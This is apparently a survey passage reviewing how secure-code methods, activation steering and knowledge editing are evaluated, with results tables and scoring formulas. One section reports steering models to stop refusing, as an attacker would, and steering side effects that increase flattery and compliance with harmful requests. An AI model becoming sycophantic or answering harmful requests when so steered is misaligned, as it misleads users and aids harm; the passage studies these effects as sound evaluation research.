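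Dai and colleagues ran the methods and the unmodified models on the same tasks and found that the methods did substantial harm. The next table gives their results for PromSec on the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, a general Python benchmark. A program counts as secure only if CodeQL, Bandit and a third scanner, Bearer, all find no problems.

| Model | Correct | Correct and secure | Correct but flagged |
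|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.8% → 31.7% | 32.2% → 24.5% | 18.6% → 7.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% → 46.2% | 37.7% → 35.6% | 22.7% → 10.6% |

PromSec more than halved the share of programs that worked but had a detected weakness, shown in the last column as the difference between the other two. This counts partly in its favour because, as *CWEval* (2025) points out, vulnerabilities in working code often go unnoticed. A developer who tests everything might accept fewer working programs in return. But joint success fell for both models, so PromSec did not make them better at writing secure code that works.

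### What CodeGuard+ changed

The security rate in the SCS-Code table comes from the SVEN researchers and excludes duplicates and programs that don't compile. If a model writes one secure program and the same vulnerable program nine times, this rate is 50%, although a user would get secure code only one time in ten. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* used CodeGuard+ and found that SVEN raised this security rate by 18.3 points on CodeGen-2.7B, to 71.9%. Joint success rose by only 3.1 points, to 29.1%, and correctness fell by 6.9 points.

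Measuring joint success required new tests, and the researchers had to rewrite many of the older prompts to make them testable. One prompt was for code to "unsubscribe" an email address, with no explanation of what that meant. They changed it to specify deleting the address from a database that runs from a local file, so the test can check whether the address is gone. They dropped prompts that were too open-ended to test. The functional tests are designed to accept unsafe programs, and a separate check covers security, so it is possible to tell why a program failed. The original CodeSecEval tests combine functionality and security, but the expanded version of CodeSecEval tests them separately.

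Later work has adopted the joint measure, including the SCS-Code and task-vector experiments in the previous section. Huang and colleagues report it as their main result, and they also tested SVEN and SafeCoder on newer models, with a baseline for each. Each cell gives the share of correct programs, then the share that are both correct and secure.

| Model | Unmodified | SVEN | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
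| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 91.0% / 69.6% | 83.0% / 70.5% | 63.9% / 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 80.9% / 61.9% | 81.0% / 61.1% | 79.8% / 67.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 81.7% / 57.0% | 81.9% / 61.0% | 65.9% / 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 91.4% / 68.8% | 85.7% / 68.1% | 68.7% / 58.1% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 84.9% / 61.8% | 83.8% / 74.2% | 81.1% / 74.8% |

SVEN did fairly little harm here, but it clearly improved joint success on only two of the five models, and SafeCoder reduced it on three. These figures come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and the older methods may not have been trained as well as they could be. The task-vector paper reports 79.3% joint success for SafeCoder on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, compared with 58.1% here, even though the two papers have similar baselines for that model. This 21-point gap is larger than most of the effects in the table, so a single reproduction is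 weak evidence of a method's quality.

### Unit tests can be too strict or too thin

Some CodeSecEval tests require exact wording that the prompt doesn't mention. In one task, a function must load a YAML file and return its contents. The tests also give it a text file and require it to return exactly "Error: Invalid file format", so a program that safely rejects the file with different wording fails.

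Wang, Luo and colleagues also wrote a "vulnerability-aware" version of each prompt, which for this task includes the required message. Across the benchmark, these prompts raised Claude 3 Opus's pass@1 from 13.8% to 39.9% and CodeLlama-7B-Instruct's from 9.2% to 24.3%. The researchers conclude that information about vulnerabilities helps models write safer code, but some of the gain could come from telling the models which strings the tests expect.

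A worse problem is that one test printed in the audit fails programs that follow its prompt. The prompt asks for a function that decodes a login token and loads it with cPickle, a Python tool that can run malicious code hidden in the data, but the test supplies a token in JSON, which cPickle can't read. For a tampered token, the function must return a sentence that begins "Exception is raised", so a program that actually raises an exception would fail too. Tessa and colleagues attribute SVEN's failure on this task to faulty decoding logic, but the test may be at least part of the cause.

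Tests written by a model can have similar problems. Dai and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B write test inputs for 1,201 tasks from SecCodePLT, then ran the benchmark's reference programs to get the expected outputs. GPT-4o passed every test on only 8.7% of the tasks. They attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks, but the tests may also fail correct programs that differ from the reference on details the prompt leaves open. When Yan and Yao used SecCodePLT's own tests, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B passed 86.3% of the cross-site scripting tasks. This comparison is suggestive at best because it covers only one type of task.

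Dai and colleagues also propose a score that gives partial credit, on the grounds that a nearly correct program can still save a developer time. If p is the share of tests that a program passes, then

score = (eᵖ − 1) / (e − 1), or 0 if a scanner finds a weakness

A secure program that passes half its tests gets a partial-credit score of 0.38. The choice of score can change whether a method appears to help. On the SecCodePLT tasks, PromSec reduced GPT-4o's joint success from 4.0% to 3.5% but raised its average partial-credit score from 0.107 to 0.123. Partial credit makes sense when a person will finish the program, but it is risky for code that runs automatically, where a single failed test might matter.

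Tests can also be too lenient. CodeSecEval averages 3.6 tests per task, and in the HumanEval work described earlier, adding many more tests exposed errors in programs that had passed. In one group of CodeGuard+ tasks, the program must return the value at a given position in a list, or −1 if the position doesn't exist. The published summary describes a test with a single position, which can check only one of those two cases. Security tests can likewise miss vulnerabilities because they try only a few attacks.

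### Missed vulnerabilities and false alarms

To find out which checkers were right, Dai and colleagues examined a random sample of programs that Mistral-7B wrote with SVEN. Their table covers 42 programs, half of which they judged vulnerable.

| Checker | Vulnerable programs caught, out of 21 | Secure programs wrongly flagged, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
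| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. Llama flagged every program in the sample, so it caught all 21, but its answers can't be used to tell safe programs from vulnerable ones. The sample is small and covers one method on one model, but sampling error can't explain a miss rate as high as CodeQL's.

CodeQL can also raise many false alarms, depending on the code and its settings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 CodeQL alerts while building *RealSec-bench*, a benchmark based on real Java projects, and found that only 40 (44.9%) were genuine. They then had three language models vote on each alert. By their percentages, the panel removed 29 of the 49 false alarms but also dismissed 6 of the 40 real vulnerabilities. A final judge model is meant to correct such mistakes. The procedure reviews only code that CodeQL has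 flagged, so it can't recover anything that CodeQL missed.

Missed vulnerabilities also affect the DuoSteer results. DuoSteer's best result was zero vulnerable programs on unsafe deserialization, but Yan and Yao caution that their rate covers only vulnerabilities CodeQL can detect. If CodeQL misses the same proportion with and without steering, the direction of the change is still right. The comparison fails if steering makes the model replace a weakness that CodeQL detects with one that it misses. The safety vector could well do this, because Yan and Yao computed it from programs that CodeQL had labelled.

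### Language models as judges of correctness

In the audit, GPT-4o's security rates are much closer to the unit-test rates than CodeQL's are, and Tessa and colleagues treat this as a sign that GPT-4o's assessments are more realistic. But two checks can have similar rates and still pass different programs. Of SafeCoder's programs, GPT-4o rated 10.1% secure and only 3.0% passed the tests, so at least 70% of the programs GPT-4o rated secure must have failed the tests. GPT-4o's rates might also be low because it flags too much code as insecure, as the two models in the hand check did.

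Yan and Yao used GPT-4.1 for a different job, deciding whether a program does what the task asks. They compared its verdicts with a human annotator's on 100 randomly chosen outputs for each type of weakness and found a kappa of about 0.87. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of programs on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each passed the same number of programs but picked them at random. For example, if both pass 75% of programs, then pₑ = 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and a kappa of 0.87 means that they agree on about 95% of programs. This agreement is strong, but an annotator who reads the code without running it could miss the same crash as the judge.

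Running the programs is therefore a useful second check. On cross-site scripting, the judge and the unit tests measured the same loss of correctness under DuoSteer, although the judge's rates were about 4 points higher throughout. On unsafe deserialization, however, the judge's correctness rate rose by about 10 points more than the unit-test rate, a difference of about five programs out of 51. The judge may have approved some programs that don't work, or the tests may have rejected some that do. Reading the programs on which they disagree would show which happened.

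## Experiments on knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness under steering

Researchers can test a program by running it, but they can rarely test a factual answer or an explanation that way. Exam questions and mathematics problems partly solve this because they have known answers. Evaluators usually ask these questions separately from the prompts that measure the target behaviour, so the results show whether steering damaged the model's general abilities, but not whether the same answer is correct and also shows the target behaviour.

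### Nineteen steering methods compared with prompting

One of the broadest comparisons uses SteerScope, a suite of 15 measures that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026. They applied it to 19 ways of steering activations, two ways of prompting and two of fine-tuning, on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The targets are 500 concepts of the AxBench kind. One measure is the AxBench rating of how clearly a reply expresses the concept. Three more cover how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. The other eleven measure side effects:

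- ratings of relevance and fluency by GPT-4o-mini;
- accuracy on MMLU, on SuperGLUE (a set of language-understanding tasks) and on the easiest problems in MATH;
- IFEval, in which a program checks whether a reply follows instructions such as a word limit;
- TruthfulQA, as a choice between a true and a false answer;
- two measures of social bias;
- the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and the share of harmless ones that it refuses.

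For each measure, the researchers compute the loss as a fraction of the scale and then average the eleven losses:

loss = (score without steering − score with steering) / range of the scale

composite side effect = sum of the eleven losses / 11

They reverse the sign where a lower score is better, as with bias. If steering cuts MATH accuracy from 70% to 48% and changes nothing else, the loss on MATH is 0.22, but the composite is only 0.22/11 = 0.02. A composite of 0.12 could mean that every measure worsened by 12 points, or that two worsened by 66 points and the rest did not change. Gains also cancel losses. For example, a vector that makes the model refuse less often will lower false refusals, which counts as a gain, but may raise the share of harmful requests it answers, which counts as a loss.

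Yang and colleagues ran most steering methods at 14 strengths. In general, the more strongly a method made the model express the concept, the larger its composite side effect. On both models, every activation-steering method that produced stronger expression of the concept than a written prompt also had a larger composite side effect. The strongest competitor to prompting, A-PSR, learns a direction and a gate that varies the strength from token to token, and applies them at every layer. It raised the concept rating by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

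The table shows part of this trade-off in a separate test on 50 concepts with English prompts. Each cell gives the changes in the concept, relevance and fluency ratings, which each range from 0 to 2. The written prompt is a short instruction that a language model composed for each concept. The fixed prompt is an instruction to mention the concept even if that makes no sense.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
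|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | +0.96 / −0.11 / −0.01 | +1.08 / −0.04 / −0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | +0.77 / −0.30 / −0.02 | +1.45 / −0.51 / +0.03 |
| A-PSR | +1.31 / −0.48 / −0.07 | +1.41 / −0.20 / −0.10 |
| Difference in means | +0.31 / −0.27 / −0.26 | +0.46 / −0.38 / −0.14 |
| Random direction | 0.00 / −0.01 / 0.00 | +0.03 / −0.02 / −0.03 |

The plain difference-in-means vector did badly in this test, producing less of the concept and causing more damage than the written prompt. The test may be a little unfair to it, because the researchers steered both models at layer 20 to match three of the learned methods. That layer is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger, and a simple vector might work better at a different layer.

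A-PSR beats the written prompt on the AxBench overall score in this test but does more damage on the wider set of measures, so steering has not yet beaten prompting outright. A developer who needs a concept to appear very strongly might still accept that damage.

The composite depends on its weights, so Yang and colleagues recomputed it with a million random sets of weights. When the weights were nearly equal, no other method had both a higher concept rating and a smaller composite than the written prompt. When a few measures carried most of the weight, at least one method beat the prompt on both in 11.4% of draws on the smaller model and 7.9% on the larger. These results are reassuring about the choice of equal weights, but users' priorities are not random. Somebody building a mathematics tutor cares mostly about MATH, which makes up one eleventh of the composite.

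None of the 15 measures involves running code. Only MATH and IFEval use a program to check text the steered model wrote. The MMLU, TruthfulQA and SuperGLUE scores come from comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, so they may miss damage to longer answers.

Steering also did more harm in languages other than English. On the smaller model, the difference-in-means vector had about the same effect on the concept rating in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English. But the average fluency loss grew from 0.26 in English to 0.58 in the other languages, which the concept rating alone would not have shown.

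### Lost knowledge or a missing answer?

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, had the model write out its reasoning before answering. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a request such as "be funny", the tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish the two, and calculates how strongly to activate each feature. The researchers used 14 such requests and 171 MMLU questions, three from each of its 57 subjects. GPT-4o-mini rated each response on five-point scales for how well it showed the behaviour and how coherent it was.

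| Model and condition | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, request in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, request in the prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
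| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered the 8B model's score by 17.8 percentage points and the 70B model's by 12.1 compared with the unmodified baseline. The paper's abstract reports larger drops, from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%, because it compares Auto Steer with prompting.

Some of the lost answers may not reflect lost knowledge. The model had to mark its final answer with a tag, and a response without a valid tag counted as wrong. Sprejer and colleagues don't report how many responses lacked one, but it is possible to work out how many would explain the whole loss. If u is the share of responses without a valid tag, then

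accuracy among tagged responses = overall accuracy / (1 − u)

If Auto Steer made the 8B model leave out the tag in about 28% of responses, and the baseline model almost never did so, the answers the steered model did give would be as accurate as the baseline's 64.1% (46.3% / (1 − 0.28) ≈ 64%). For the 70B model, the corresponding omission rate is about 14%. If the steered model rarely left out the tag, its lower score came from choosing wrong answers.

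The closest evidence is the link between coherence and accuracy. Responses with coherence ratings near 1 were right 30–35% of the time, while those rated 5 were right 70–90%. The researchers conclude that steering disrupts the computation behind the reasoning. They may be right, but missing tags were also much more common in incoherent responses, and this alone would produce the same pattern. Their data should include the tag counts, so somebody could settle the question without a new experiment.

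Both failures leave a user without a usable answer. The distinction matters more to a developer, who could probably fix a missing tag by asking the model again.

The losses varied a lot with the behaviour. On the 8B model, accuracy stayed at about 61% for concise, diplomatic and persuasive answers. It fell to 33.3% for emotional answers, 32.2% for humorous ones and 24.7%, about what guessing would give, for educational ones. One of the 14 requests was to be misleading, so wrong answers there might count as success. But even zero accuracy on that request would have lowered the average by less than five points.

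Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. This recommendation is weak for the 70B model, where prompting raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, because a method that does almost nothing will usually preserve accuracy. They also tested Auto Steer only at its default strength. Many customers would use it that way, but a lower strength might have kept much of the effect with a smaller loss of accuracy.

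### A method with almost no average loss

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, found large capability losses with some steering methods and almost none with another. They tested four ways of computing a steering vector on eight behaviours, such as refusal and survival instinct, and measured capability on RACE (reading comprehension), OpenBookQA (elementary science), GLUE (language understanding) and MMLU. They scored every benchmark from the probabilities of the listed answers, so a missing tag can't explain the losses.

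The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the eight behaviours. CAA is contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues. ITI trains a classifier to separate activations with and without the behaviour and uses the classifier's direction. PCA uses the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most.

| Model and method | RACE | MMLU | OpenBookQA | GLUE |
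|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, CAA | −0.3 | +0.1 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, ITI | −9.6 | −5.3 | −5.4 | +0.4 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, PCA | −20.4 | −14.4 | −16.3 | +3.6 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, CAA | −0.4 | +2.4 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, ITI | −3.0 | +1.4 | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, PCA | −4.1 | +0.4 | −4.0 | −3.1 |

The results for CAA are good evidence that adding a vector doesn't have to damage a model's knowledge. They are averages, though, and some targets did worse. Steering Gemma 7B towards short-sighted rewards with CAA lowered its OpenBookQA accuracy from 66% to 59%. PCA's losses on the 7B model mostly came without any gain in the target behaviour, since the average probability of the target answer fell on seven of the eight tasks.

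The choice of steering strength may explain part of the difference between methods. Ding and colleagues fix one operating point per method and model. Their formal rule picks the strength that most increases the target behaviour on separate calibration data, with no penalty for wrong answers on the capability tests. On the Llama models, the rule gave CAA a multiplier of 1 and the other methods a multiplier of 20. These multipliers don't show which method steered more strongly, because the vectors come from different procedures.

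The benchmark then applies three pass-or-fail tests, which the researchers call gates:

1. Control. The average probability of the target answer must reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15, accuracy on the target must rise by at least 5 points, and the effect must not vary too much between questions.
2. Utility. Average accuracy on the four capability benchmarks may fall by at most 2 points.
3. Robustness. When the researchers disturb the prompt, for example by assigning the model a role or encoding the question in Base64 (a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits), the target probability must stay above 80% of its undisturbed value in every test.

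In the published comparison, which covers refusal on four models, CAA passed the utility gate on every model and ITI failed it on all four. Both methods failed the control gate on every model. None of the 128 combinations of model, method and behaviour in the full results passed the control gate either, so it can't help a developer choose between methods. The required rise of 0.15 is also harder to achieve when the model already behaves well. Llama 2 7B Chat gave the refusing answer a probability of 0.65 without steering, so it needed 0.80 to pass, and CAA reached 0.77. Most of the behaviour tests seem to have about 50 questions, since the accuracies are all multiples of two points. With so few questions, three of them can decide whether accuracy rose enough.

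The utility gate resembles a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin, but Ding and colleagues compare the margin with the measured change, not with a confidence interval. Averaging also hides some losses. On Qwen2.5-7B, CAA's refusal vector passed with an average fall of 1.75 points, although accuracy on GLUE fell by 4 points.

CAA on Gemma 7B was the only combination to pass the robustness gate, and it seems to have passed because its effect was weak to begin with. The target probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48 under Base64, or 83% of the original. On Llama 2 7B Chat, it fell from 0.77 to 0.51, or 66% of the original, which was too low to pass. With two options, guessing gives about 0.50, so both models ended up near chance. The main comparison has no figures for unsteered models on the encoded questions. These small models may be unable to read Base64, in which case the test shows little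 about steering.

### Unintended changes in safety behaviour

A model can keep its exam scores and still become less safe. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on refusal, hallucination and bias, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. They summarise the unintended changes, which they call entanglement, as

entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on all the other datasets)

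Entanglement squares each score change, so gains and losses can't cancel as they can in SteerScope's composite. If four scores change by +10, −10, 0 and 0 points, their average change is zero, but their entanglement is √(200/4), or about 7 points. Entanglement is therefore a better measure of how unpredictable steering is, but a worse measure of harm, because it also rises when scores only improve.

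On average, reasoning changed by less than 2%. This may understate the damage steering can do, because the default procedure discards any setting that noticeably changes the model's next-word predictions on ordinary instructions. A setting that badly damaged reasoning would often fail this filter. Without the filter, steering towards refusal or hallucination targets became more effective, and total entanglement often more than doubled. One of the reasoning tests, GPQA, is also so hard that models of this size usually score not far above chance, so their accuracy has little room to fall.

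Social behaviour, which covers flattery, favouritism towards brands, claims to human traits and attempts to keep the user talking, changed the most and worsened by up to 76%. Steering against hallucination also moved the models' political answers, by up to 28% to the left in one model and 25% to the right in another. On Llama, steering to keep the model faithful to a supplied text also made it more likely to answer harmful requests and to agree with toxic statements.

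In the refusal experiments, Siu and colleagues steered the models to stop refusing, as an attacker would, because steering towards refusal is known to make a model refuse everything. The damage to social behaviour and moral judgement that followed shows what else an attack may change, but it does not measure what happens when a developer tries to make a model safer.

### Truthfulness steering and the option of saying nothing

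Truthfulness is an unusual target for steering because the intended change is itself a kind of correctness. But a model can avoid all false statements by answering every question with "I have no comment", so Kenneth Li and colleagues scored TruthfulQA answers for both truth and informativeness when they introduced Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) in 2023. They trained probes to find attention heads whose activations distinguished true answers from false ones, then shifted those activations towards the true side while the model generated text. A stronger shift made the model more truthful but less helpful.

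An invented example with 100 questions shows why both scores matter:

| Answers | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 55 | 40 |
| True but uninformative | 0 | 50 |
| False | 45 | 10 |

The share of answers that are true rises from 55% to 90%, while the number of useful true answers falls from 55 to 40. The steered model gives 35 fewer false answers and at least 15 fewer correct ones. A medical service might welcome that change but a trivia game would not, so a report should give both the share of true answers and the number of useful true answers.

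Newer tests of truthfulness steering rarely count the correct answers that steering loses. For invented facts, one of the two kinds of hallucination they separate, Siu and colleagues report the share of prompts on which the model does not hallucinate. Steering hardly changed this share on Gemma and Qwen, but two methods improved it by roughly 50% on Llama. The share can rise because the model answers more questions correctly or because it declines more of them, and the main results don't separate the two.

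One of their tests checks whether the model contradicts a supplied text. It gives the model a passage that conflicts with what it learned in training and counts the passage's version as correct. A vector that improves this score makes the model rely more on the supplied text, which might make it repeat more falsehoods when the text is wrong. The hallucination task in Ding and colleagues' benchmark can't replace this test, because it appears to give credit for the hallucinated answer, as Panickssery and colleagues' original dataset does. The clearest measure of lost correct answers is the 16-point drop in Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score under an honesty method, described in an earlier section.

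Tests of sycophancy have the same problem. Siu and colleagues use GPT-4o to judge whether a reply agrees uncritically with the user, but the score doesn't depend on whether the user was right. A vector that made a model reject every correction would score well. A fairer test would have the user challenge both correct and wrong answers, then count how many correct answers the model keeps and how many wrong ones it fixes, but none of the experiments in this section does this.

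### Which explanations researchers have tested

Two results suggest that side effects depend on a steering vector's direction as well as its size. Random directions test whether any disturbance of the activations harms a model. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, the study of 67 behaviours, they changed the judge's scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, while the typical significant side effect of a real vector was 0.20 to 0.25. Yang and colleagues found that some weak vectors slightly raised the 2B model's MMLU score, and that reversing the vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss.

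Alternatively, the behaviour may conflict with the task. For example, a model may reason less carefully when its response is meant to be funny. Sprejer and colleagues argue against this because prompting for the same behaviours did not lower accuracy. Their test is weak, because prompting also produced less of the behaviour than steering did. A better test would compare prompted and steered responses that show the behaviour equally strongly.

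Ding and colleagues suggest that steering vectors that reduce capability overlap with directions the model uses to answer questions. For refusal on Llama 2 7B Chat, they measured an overlap of 0.086 for ITI, which lowered average capability by 11 points, and 0.078 for CAA, which raised it by 1.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, this difference is tiny, and the two vectors also differ in strength, so the result hardly supports the explanation.

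Siu and colleagues propose superposition as an explanation for the damage, and they state that this is a hypothesis. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so steering one concept also moves others. Testing the hypothesis would require finding the features that a vector disturbs and showing that protecting them prevents the damage.

### Forecasting side effects

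Even without a settled explanation, a developer could avoid some harm by predicting it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* gives good evidence against the usual shortcut, which is to assume that similar steering vectors have similar effects. Even the best of several versions of the similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that similarity is the same in both directions, while side effects are often asymmetric. On one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

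The paper's own forecast needs only ordinary, unsteered text:

1. Record the model's activations at the layer where steering would happen and at a later layer, while it writes normally.
2. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones.
3. For each behaviour, fit a probe r that predicts the judge's score for that behaviour from the later activations.
4. To forecast the effect of a steering vector v on that behaviour, compute the dot product of Wv and r.

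If Wv = (2, 1) and r = (−1, 0.5), their dot product is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so steering is forecast to suppress the behaviour. Forecasting required about 1,300 to 2,000 generated texts per model, while measuring the effects directly required about 128,000.

For the 10% of side effects it predicted would be largest, the method got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. These predictions could help a developer decide what to test first, but they are much too unreliable to replace testing. The method is also worse at predicting the size of an effect than a baseline that uses measurements from other vectors to learn which behaviours tend to change under steering.

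The forecasts also cover only an LLM judge's ratings of behaviours such as thoroughness, not whether answers are correct. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours. The same method could in principle forecast the loss of correct answers if a probe were trained to recognise them, but such a probe may be harder to build.

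### Steering only some prompts

If steering does most of its harm on prompts that never needed it, one remedy is to leave those prompts unsteered. Siu and colleagues tested a gate that compares a prompt's activations with a stored pattern and applies the vector only when the match is close enough. For refusal, the gate kept the effect of unfiltered steering and reduced unintended changes to about the level of filtered steering. For hallucination, gated steering was usually the most effective of the three, with only slightly more unintended changes. It worked poorly for bias because the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, so the gate applied the vector when it shouldn't have.

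A gate can keep a refusal vector from being applied to mathematics questions, which might eliminate the loss on a test like MMLU. It doesn't reduce the damage on prompts that are still steered. If a vector makes security-related code safer but less likely to run, a perfect gate will still apply it to every security-related task, and the code for those tasks will fail to run as often as it would without the gate.

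### Training the model to tolerate steering

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, change the model that receives the vector. They replace one layer's feed-forward block with a transcoder, a wider network that does the same job using features of which only a few are active at once. While they train it, they also apply a temporary steering vector, and they minimise the sum of three losses:

total loss = failure to show the target under steering + change on protected prompts under steering + change on all text without steering

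"Change" here means the difference between the new model's next-word probabilities and the original model's. After training, the researchers discard the temporary vector, freeze the transcoder and fit an ordinary steering method on its features.

The experiments target corrigibility, measured by choices between two answers, and the protected prompts are harmful requests that the model should keep refusing. On harmful requests from three datasets held out of training, one type of learned vector made Gemma 3 4B comply 42.5% of the time. With the replacement layer, this fell to 14.4%, and on Gemma 3 12B compliance fell from 35.0% to 12.9%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the corrigibility score rose from 74.1% to 84.7% while compliance with harmful requests also fell. The replacement layer also made contrastive activation addition safer on all three models, but the effect on corrigibility varied.

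These are large reductions, and the protection carried over to datasets not used in training. However, they support superposition as the cause only indirectly. The replacement layer has sparser features than the original, as that explanation requires, but it was also trained directly to keep refusing under steering, so comparing it with the original model can't separate the two effects. A replacement layer with dense features and the same training would be a better comparison.

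The training objective protects only what the researchers put in it. General text appears in the third loss, which applies when steering is off, so a vector could damage the model's arithmetic or code without raising the training loss. The method allows protected prompts other than harmful requests, so a developer could add mathematics problems and programming tasks, then check whether the steered model still answers them correctly.

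## Editing facts in a model: edit success and later use

Most edits stay in a model's weights, so they can affect every later answer, including those unrelated to the edited fact. Papers on editing often report success rates above 95%, but in the usual test the model receives part of the correct answer while it is answering.

### How teacher forcing scores an answer

Under teacher forcing, the evaluator replaces the tokens a model has written so far with the correct ones before each new prediction. If the prompt is x and the target answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the test goes as follows:

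1. Give the model x, note the token it ranks highest and compare it with y₁.
2. Whatever the model chose, add y₁ to the prompt and compare the next prediction with y₂.
3. Continue until the model has made n predictions, then stop.
4. Divide the number of matches by n.

Suppose the question is "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" and the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with each word as one token. In this invented example, the edited model would begin its own answer with "Marie":

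| Step | Text the model reads after the question | Prediction | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | Marie | No |
| 2 | Wilhelm | Conrad | Yes |
| 3 | Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen | Yes |

The score is 2/3, even though the model would have generated "Marie Curie" on its own. Any model trained on text about Röntgen can probably continue "Wilhelm" with "Conrad", so the edit may have contributed nothing to the two matches.

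An evaluator that cuts answers off at the length of the target also misses problems in the text after that point. It would give full marks to two answers from an edited model in the study described next. The model answered this same question with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. When the target was "April 1st", it wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd."

Teacher forcing gives no help when the target is a single token, because there are no earlier answer tokens to supply. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that with Llama 3's tokenizer, 98% of the target answers in CounterFact, a standard editing benchmark, are a single token, compared with 16% in KAMEL, another collection of facts. An editor can therefore do very well on CounterFact without showing that it can insert a longer answer.

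### Letting the model write its own answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much these choices matter. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets. For each of three models, they kept only the questions the unedited model got wrong, which left 10,213 to 12,715 per model. They then used up to six editing methods to insert the right answers, starting from the original model for each edit.

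The results were scored in two ways. The standard evaluation gives the model only the question, uses teacher forcing and a fixed answer length, and measures the share of matching tokens. The free-generation evaluation puts a task instruction before the question and lets the model generate an answer until it stops on its own. A language model then judges whether the answer is correct.

On QAEdit, average success was 95.6% under the standard evaluation and 38.9% under free generation. (The 38.5% in the paper's abstract is for Llama 2 alone.) Success also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on one older benchmark and from 96.5% to 55.7% on another, CounterFact. QAEdit's questions are therefore a little harder, but most of the gap comes from the scoring.

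These averages combine very different methods. GRACE, which stores corrections in a separate lookup table, and WISE, which adds a separate memory module, fixed an average of about 7% of the errors on QAEdit under free generation. The other four methods, which include older editors such as ROME, averaged about 56%.

Yang and colleagues also changed the evaluation one part at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 of the questions. The table combines their separate comparisons into a single sequence, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and MEMIT extends ROME to edit many facts at once.

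| Evaluation | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Add a task instruction | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Stop supplying correct tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Use a judge instead of token matches | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

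For the four methods other than GRACE, success falls most when the model generates until it stops on its own. Removing the correct tokens lowers their success by 8 to 25 points. GRACE already loses most of its success when an instruction appears before the question, probably because the new wording no longer matches the stored entry.

How much each change affects the score depends on the order of the changes. Without the task instruction, removing the correct tokens lowers ROME's score by less than 2 points, but letting the model keep generating lowers it by almost 48. The instruction seems to help the edited models finish their answers.

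Testing edits by free generation may be slightly too strict for some purposes. If an answer repeats "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times, a person still learns the right name, though a program that copies the answer into a database would store the repetition. An answer that adds a false statement to the right name is worse, because a reader may believe both.

### Negated and true-or-false questions

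Even if an edited model writes the new fact by itself, it may not be able to use that fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, call the success of editing illusory. They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 with nine methods descended from ROME, then tested the new facts in two other forms.

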